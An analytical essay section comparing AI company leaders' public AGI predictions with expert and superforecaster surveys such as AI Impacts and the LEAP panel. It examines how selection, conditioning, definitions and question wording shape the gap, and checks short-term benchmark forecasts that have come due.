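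A randomised experiment could measure exaggeration without waiting for people to make public predictions. Researchers would recruit people who agreed to have their forecasts published under their names, then tell a random half that their answers would stay anonymous. Comparing the two groups' forecasts would show how publicity changes what people say, but not who stays silent, because everyone in the experiment would have agreed to speak publicly.

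## Company leaders and expert surveys in 2025 and 2026

In 2015, AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys that had as few as 21 respondents. Its own 2023 survey had 2,778. Some of the best-known early dates now come from a few people who run AI companies. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters, collected predictions by four of them: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

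The table compares their statements with the main surveys. The panel's dates come from the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives the 2023 survey result and the median from Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts. The December 2024 results, which AI Impacts published only in September 2026, are from Portfolio.

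| Who | When asked or speaking | Event | Predicted date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | December 2024 | AI smarter than any single human | "Increasingly likely" by the end of 2025 |
| Musk | December 2024 | AI smarter than all humans combined | About 100% likely by 2030 |
| Amodei | January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost everything | 2026 or 2027 |
| Altman | January 2025 | AGI, undefined | Probably by January 2029 |
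| Hassabis | August 2025 | AGI with all human cognitive abilities | 2030 to 2035, possibly the early end |
| Metaculus forecasters | 2025 | General AI, as the site defines it | 2031 |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | The same | 2042 |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 |
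| Panel experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Panel superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |

The gap depends on which rows one compares. Altman's date is two years before the Metaculus median, 13 years before the researchers' 2042, 21 years before the panel experts' 2050 and 69 years before 2098. The leaders also disagree. Hassabis's range ends eight years after Amodei's and four years after the Metaculus median.

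None of the four gave a median date. Altman's "probably" implies that he thought AGI more likely than not by January 2029, so his median was presumably before then. Hassabis said only "maybe" about his range. Converting such remarks into years involves the same guesswork as Armstrong's conversions of older predictions.

### The LEAP panel

The institute began its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to survey its members monthly for three years. When the institute reported the first three rounds, the experts included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy. The panel also had 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, whose answers the institute reweighted to represent the US population.

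*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's white paper, describes the panel as an attempt to map the full range of views on AI, which little earlier work had done systematically. Members give probabilities and explain them in writing. The institute can check the outcomes of many questions, so it will eventually know which members forecast well. But people who agree to forecast every month may be more interested in the future of AI than their colleagues are.

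The institute concluded from the first three rounds that its median expert expected much less progress than company leaders did. For example, the median expert thought US white-collar employment would grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if past trends continued. Amodei had said AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. When someone online claimed that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030, Musk replied that this was "about right".

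Musk's reply contradicts the experts' forecast, but Amodei's remark may not. Amodei said what *could* happen, and an expert whose median forecast is 2% growth might still see a one-in-ten chance of mass unemployment. A warning and a median forecast describe different parts of a person's beliefs, just as the title of *AI 2027* and its writers' medians did.

### The "23%" result

The broadest comparison between experts and leaders used three scenarios for 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cancer cures on its own. The institute originally reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance. A reader, Yarrow Bouchard, spotted that this was a mistake, and titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, then explained it.

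The survey had actually asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of progress. This is a forecast of a vote. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, she expects 20% to choose "rapid" anyway. Her best forecast of the vote is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

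even though she still gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The best answer also depends on how the institute scores the forecasts. A score based on squared errors, which the institute used, rewards the average of 36%, while one based on absolute errors would reward an answer of 20%.

The calculation also works in reverse. If every expert shared her view of the panel, an average answer of 23% would mean that they gave rapid progress only a 4% chance. If they expected 10% of panelists to choose "rapid" wrongly, the same average would mean a 16% chance. If they expected only 60% to recognise rapid progress and 5% to see it where there was none, it would mean a 33% chance. Readers therefore cannot tell from the published figure how likely experts thought rapid progress was.

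Respondents may not have made any of these calculations. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, and did not restate at the end what respondents were supposed to estimate. One superforecaster said he had misread it. Nobody knows how many others simply gave the probability of rapid progress, but if many did, the original description was close to right by accident.

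The institute corrected both the white paper and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. It defended the question, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario has happened, whereas a vote gives a result it can use to score forecasts. It also thought the error had little effect on the report's main findings, since each had other support. titotal accepted both points but wanted the survey to also ask for the probability directly, because two people with opposite views of AI could predict the same vote.

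The correction did not answer Bouchard's other objection. Even the "slow" scenario includes robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030, which Bouchard thought very unlikely. Respondents who agreed had no slower scenario to choose. Such an ambitious baseline may also have made fast progress seem more normal to respondents. The three scenarios could therefore make experts' views look closer to those of company leaders than they are.

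### Are the leaders typical insiders?

The leaders may hold unusual views, or they may be saying what most people inside their companies believe. LEAP offers some evidence that their views are unusual. The institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry experts and policy experts, two groups at a time, on every forecast that clearly concerned faster or slower AI progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons, or 7.8%, showed a statistically significant difference. The institute concluded that people in industry were not systematically more optimistic than the other experts.

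Chance alone would produce about 20 significant results among 408 comparisons at the 5% level. Thirty-two is somewhat more, but many of the comparisons involve the same people and questions, so their errors tend to be correlated. The institute's reading is reasonable for industry as a whole.

The conclusion is much less secure for the companies the four leaders run. Only 20 of the 76 industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and xAI is not on that list. If everyone else's dates followed the lognormal distribution used earlier, with a median of 30 years and s = 0.8, and these 20 people expected AI in half the time, the median for all 76 would be about 25 years. Two groups of 76 drawn from the *same* distribution would often differ by four or five years by chance, so one comparison would probably miss even this large a difference between the 20 and everyone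 else. A consistent difference might show up across many questions, but only if someone looked at the 20 separately.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) did find a difference between researchers at frontier companies and those at universities. In its interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, those at universities were more sceptical that AI improving itself would lead to explosive growth. This is a narrower subject than AGI timelines, and the sample is again small. But the finding fits the survey in which Anthropic staff were far more likely than the US public to expect a Nobel-level AI discovery by 2030.

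Public interviews cannot settle the question because the insiders who give them are also a selected group. In 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research released interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the Czech news report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, published by SMARTmania, Palisade acknowledged that it had found people through its own contacts, that most of those who agreed had something to say, and that safety teams were over-represented. An employee who works on making chatbots cheaper and has no strong opinion about AGI would be unlikely to appear.

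The most plausible reading is that people at frontier companies expect AI earlier than most experts do, and that their leaders' public dates are early even for that group. LEAP is consistent with this but does not establish it. An anonymous survey of several hundred employees across these companies, using a single definition, would be far more informative than another comparison between industry and academia.

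### Conditioning makes the gap larger

Some differences between the leaders' dates and the surveys' dates are unrelated to who speaks publicly. For example, LEAP's 2050 median applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, while the leaders attached no such condition to their dates. This difference makes the gap look smaller than it is.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' medians were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying each by 0.8 gives the chance without the condition:

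| By | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Chance without that condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The unconditional 50% point is halfway between the 40% and 60% rows. If the chance rises steadily over those 15 years, it reaches 50% in the middle of 2057, or about 2058 when rounded. This date is approximate because the median expert may differ between the two questions, so the group's medians don't combine exactly as one person's probabilities would. The 50% point could also be a little earlier, since the chance of arrival in a given year may be higher near 2050 than near 2065.

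Removing the condition therefore widens the gap with Altman's date from 21 years to about 29. Superforecasters' unconditional median must also be later than 2047, because 80% × 50% gives only a 40% chance by then. AI Impacts set a milder condition, that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Researchers who think a war or an economic collapse might delay AI would give a later date without that assumption.

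### Definition and wording

Different definitions probably explain more of the gap, though nobody can measure precisely how much. LEAP defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A model could be better than most people at most things, as Amodei described, and still fail this test because it performs badly in one occupation or costs too much to run.

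The panel must also recognise that AGI exists. If experts expect their colleagues to take three years to agree that it does, they should give a date three years later than when they expect AGI to arrive. The panel could also vote too early, if it mistakes an impressive system for AGI.

A stricter definition does not always produce a later date. AI Impacts' definition covers every task, including physical ones, and requires machines to be cheaper as well as better. Yet the researchers it surveyed gave 2042, earlier than the 2050 that LEAP's experts gave for non-physical work. The surveys had different respondents, and AI Impacts asked only whether machines could do the tasks, not whether such machines were on the market. Even so, the respondents evidently did not base their dates on a careful reading of the definitions.

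The strongest evidence of this comes from two AI Impacts questions. One asks when machines will be able to do every task, and the other asks when they will be able to do every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so the first milestone should imply the second or come close to it. The dates were 69 years apart in 2023 and 56 years apart in December 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors* gives no definite explanation for the gap. People answering about occupations first considered when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. This may have brought obstacles to mind that the question about tasks did not.

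Later writers can mistake such a wording effect for a difference in definition. AI Impacts defines the earlier milestone as machines beating people at every task, but Sarma and colleagues describe it as machines doing most professions as well as a typical person. If that were the definition, it would explain much of the gap, because doing most jobs is easier than doing all of them.

As in Zhang and colleagues' survey, researchers gave earlier dates when asked for a number of years than when asked for a probability. In 2023, AI Impacts asked half its respondents how many years it would take until there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI. This group's 50% date was 17 years away. The other half gave the probability at fixed points, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and their 50% date was 34 years away. Combining both groups gave 24 years, or 2047. The same pattern had appeared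 in 2016 and 2022.

Company leaders usually talk in years, so their statements are more like answers to the first kind of question. Applying the 2023 ratio of 17 to 24 to the December 2024 median of 18 years gives about 13 years, or late 2037. This rough adjustment would cut the gap between researchers and Altman's date from 13 years to about nine, and put the researchers only two years beyond the end of Hassabis's range.

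In the 2023 survey's third approach, researchers estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median time to cover the rest would be 19 years, which gives a date of 2042. However, 60% of researchers thought progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area.

Researchers' answers came close to the leaders' dates in another October 2026 survey. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, the publication Cybernews asked 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers. It described AGI as a system that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it had not been trained for. About 22% said that AGI already existed, 24% expected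 it within two years and 19% in three to five. The median answer was therefore three to five years.

This definition is much looser than LEAP's, and the question was asked almost two years after AI Impacts' last survey, by which time AI had improved a great deal. The sample is also small, and how Cybernews recruited it matters as much as its size. The survey is therefore poor evidence of the field's median date. But some researchers say that AGI is already here, so not every early date in 2026 comes from a company leader.

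### Who answered the researcher surveys

If the surveys mainly reached researchers who expect late dates, that would explain part of the gap between public predictions and survey answers. AI Impacts tried to prevent this kind of selection and to measure what remained. For its 2023 survey, it wrote individually to everyone it could find who had published at six leading venues, paid respondents and described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% took part, and 95% of those finished. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that 96% of those who saw a typical question answered it, so few people could have left because they disliked the questions.

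The survey doesn't seem to have attracted mainly people with a special interest in AGI, since only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. This makes it a useful contrast to earlier surveys conducted at AGI conferences, where the whole audience had thought about the question.

Many of the checks concern estimates of the risk of human extinction, because critics suspected that worried researchers had inflated them. The best evidence about timelines comes from comparing groups. People who did their undergraduate studies in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invited researcher, and they expected human-level AI earlier. Correcting for this would make the survey date earlier. For example, if they made up 40% of respondents, they would be about 48% of everyone invited. If they also expected human-level AI in 20 years and everyone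 else expected it in 40, the correction would lower the overall average by only about a year and a half.

The shortage of researchers from frontier companies could matter more. But if they make up a small part of the field, including all of them would not move its median far. For example, if 100 people have the lognormal timelines used above, adding ten who all expect AI very soon moves the median from 30 years to about 27.

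AI Impacts also found only weak evidence that people refuse to take part because of their opinions. Based on a tiny informal poll, opinions might explain about a tenth of refusals. The known participation problems therefore make the researchers' dates somewhat late, but are too small to explain a gap of more than a decade.

The two surveys also calculate their medians differently. AI Impacts' "2047" is the year when the average of researchers' fitted curves reaches 50%, whereas LEAP reports the middle expert's answer. Adamczewski showed that such choices affect the result, so comparing the two surveys to the nearest year would be pointless.

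### Inside knowledge, incentives and selection

Company leaders see unreleased models and internal research, so their early dates might reflect better information. If so, outsiders should move towards those dates as the results become public, which is the same test as for AGI researchers. Researchers' median date has moved earlier, and LEAP members now expect AI to have a larger effect on society by 2040 than they did in 2025.

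LEAP measured that effect on a ten-point scale where credit cards rate a 7 and the rise of humans a 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in about nine months, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. But 74% of people stayed within a point of their old forecast and 11% lowered it by more than a point, so the public evidence did not persuade everyone of the leaders' view.

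Inside knowledge also helps more with near-term predictions. Seeing a model some months before its release helps a leader predict next year's products, but it helps much less in predicting whether AI will outperform every professional in 2029 or 2045, unless the unreleased work solves some problem that outsiders think will take decades. Leaders cannot prove that it does without revealing the work, but their own technical staff could confirm in an anonymous survey that they expect the same dates.

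The leaders could be exaggerating to attract money and talent, as Ben did in the five-person example. Comparing their predictions with the LEAP panel's answers cannot show whether they are, because those answers reflect other people's beliefs.

Expert selection probably affected the leaders too. Someone who thought AGI was 80 years away would have had little reason to found a company to build it. The people who run these companies are therefore likely to expect it earlier than most researchers do, even if they know no more than those researchers and say exactly what they think.

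Journalists would report a company leader's date whether it was early or late, so this is not publication bias. Publication bias can still enter when someone chooses which remarks to quote. The institute introduced its quotations as examples of "aggressive predictions", so they are not a representative sample of what leaders have said. They also leave out the many executives who have given no date.

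People with no company to promote also predict early dates. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast for general AI moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. Bouchard described the site as known for optimism about AI and heavily used by communities in which belief in near-term AGI is strong. Its forecasters choose which questions to answer, much as public speakers choose to speak, but they are scored on accuracy and most gain little from attention. Self-selection, better forecasting or both could explain their early median.

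LEAP's superforecasters earned their place by predicting geopolitical events, not by choosing a career in AI. They come closer than any earlier group to well-informed outsiders, whose forecasts could reveal a selection effect among experts. If enthusiasm for AI had made the experts' dates decades too early, the superforecasters should have given much later ones. They gave 2047, while the experts gave 2050. The superforecasters may have followed expert opinion, so this isn't conclusive, but it counts against a very large selection effect among the panel's experts.

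There is no reliable estimate of how many years each of these causes accounts for, but the survey results suggest an order of importance. Changing the milestone from tasks to occupations moves researchers' dates by more than half a century, and changing the form of the question doubles the number of years they predict. Conditioning accounts for about eight years, and the measured differences in participation for perhaps one or two. Because the survey effects are this large, the gap between the leaders and the surveys can't be used to estimate publication bias, and it is no reason to raise the 2015 estimate of less than a decade.

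### Forecasts that have come due

The surveys might represent experts' views well, but those views could still be wrong. It is too early to check forecasts of AGI decades from now, but several of LEAP's shorter-term forecasts have been followed by results that the experts did not expect.

In November and December 2025, panelists forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the 2030 forecast nearly five years early. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says that the 2026 question will therefore resolve at 33% or higher, even if models do worse on later sets of problems.

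The test was small, which makes this result less dramatic. A reader pointed out that it had only 15 problems, so 33% means five problems and the experts' 14% means about two. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and three different ones between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to what AI could already do. But the experts' underestimate is harder to dismiss because experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three earlier tests, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY.

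FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, provides similar evidence. In LEAP's first rounds, 23% of experts and 6% of the public predicted that AI would saturate it by the end of 2030. The institute described saturation as AI being able to solve, unaided, a typical problem that might take a doctoral student several days. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the 43 problems in a corrected version of the hardest tier. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared that tier saturated.

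Most experts' predictions therefore seem to have been more than four years too late. How the forecast formally resolves depends on the score and benchmark version named in the question. The corrected set did not exist when panelists answered, and a result on one tier does not necessarily count as a result on the whole benchmark.

LEAP's forecast about METR is still open. METR, which tests AI models, estimates the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a model completes 80% of the time. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

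The public's forecast was already too low, with more than seven months of the year left. The experts' and superforecasters' forecasts were not yet too low, but another half-hour gain would make them so. The survey stayed open until 11 May, so anyone who answered in its last days could have seen the new result.

The experts' longer-range forecast, that models would reach eight hours by 2030, looks odd beside this one. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of 2026 requires doubling about every seven months, but going from 3.4 to eight by 2030 requires doubling less than once every two years. The superforecasters' date of 2028 implies a milder slowdown. Perhaps the experts had reasons to expect progress to slow, or perhaps they gave a distant-sounding year because the task sounded hard. Median answers to separate questions can also come from different people. If experts often give distant-sounding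 years for tasks that sound hard, long-range survey dates may be too late for reasons unrelated to publication bias.

LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. If the proof announced in September 2026 survives checking, the event will have happened 14 years before that deadline. That would not make the forecast wrong, because "by 2040" includes 2026. Judging the forecast's timing would require the probability that the same experts gave for 2026.

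There is much less to grade among the leaders' predictions, because only one in the table, Musk's about the end of 2025, has passed its date. It failed, though Musk had called the event only "increasingly likely". Amodei's prediction runs to the end of 2027, Altman's to January 2029 and Hassabis's to 2035. Musk's failure is weak evidence about the other three, though Todd's broader comparison also found that leaders tended to be somewhat early while experts were late.

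The two kinds of error are hard to compare because they concern different things. Survey respondents expected AI to pass tests later than it did, but AI can pass tests long before it can do every professional's job. Musk expected general intelligence too early. Any forecast of general intelligence that has already proved wrong must have been too early, because the later predicted dates have not arrived. The same was true of the chess forecasts at the end of 1996.

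If Altman's January 2029 and the LEAP panel's unconditional median of 2058 referred to the same event, then by the midpoint rule from the five-person example, Altman would be closer if it happened before the middle of 2043. He could therefore miss by more than a decade and still do better than the panel's median. Against the researchers' 2042, he would be closer only if the event happened before the middle of 2035.
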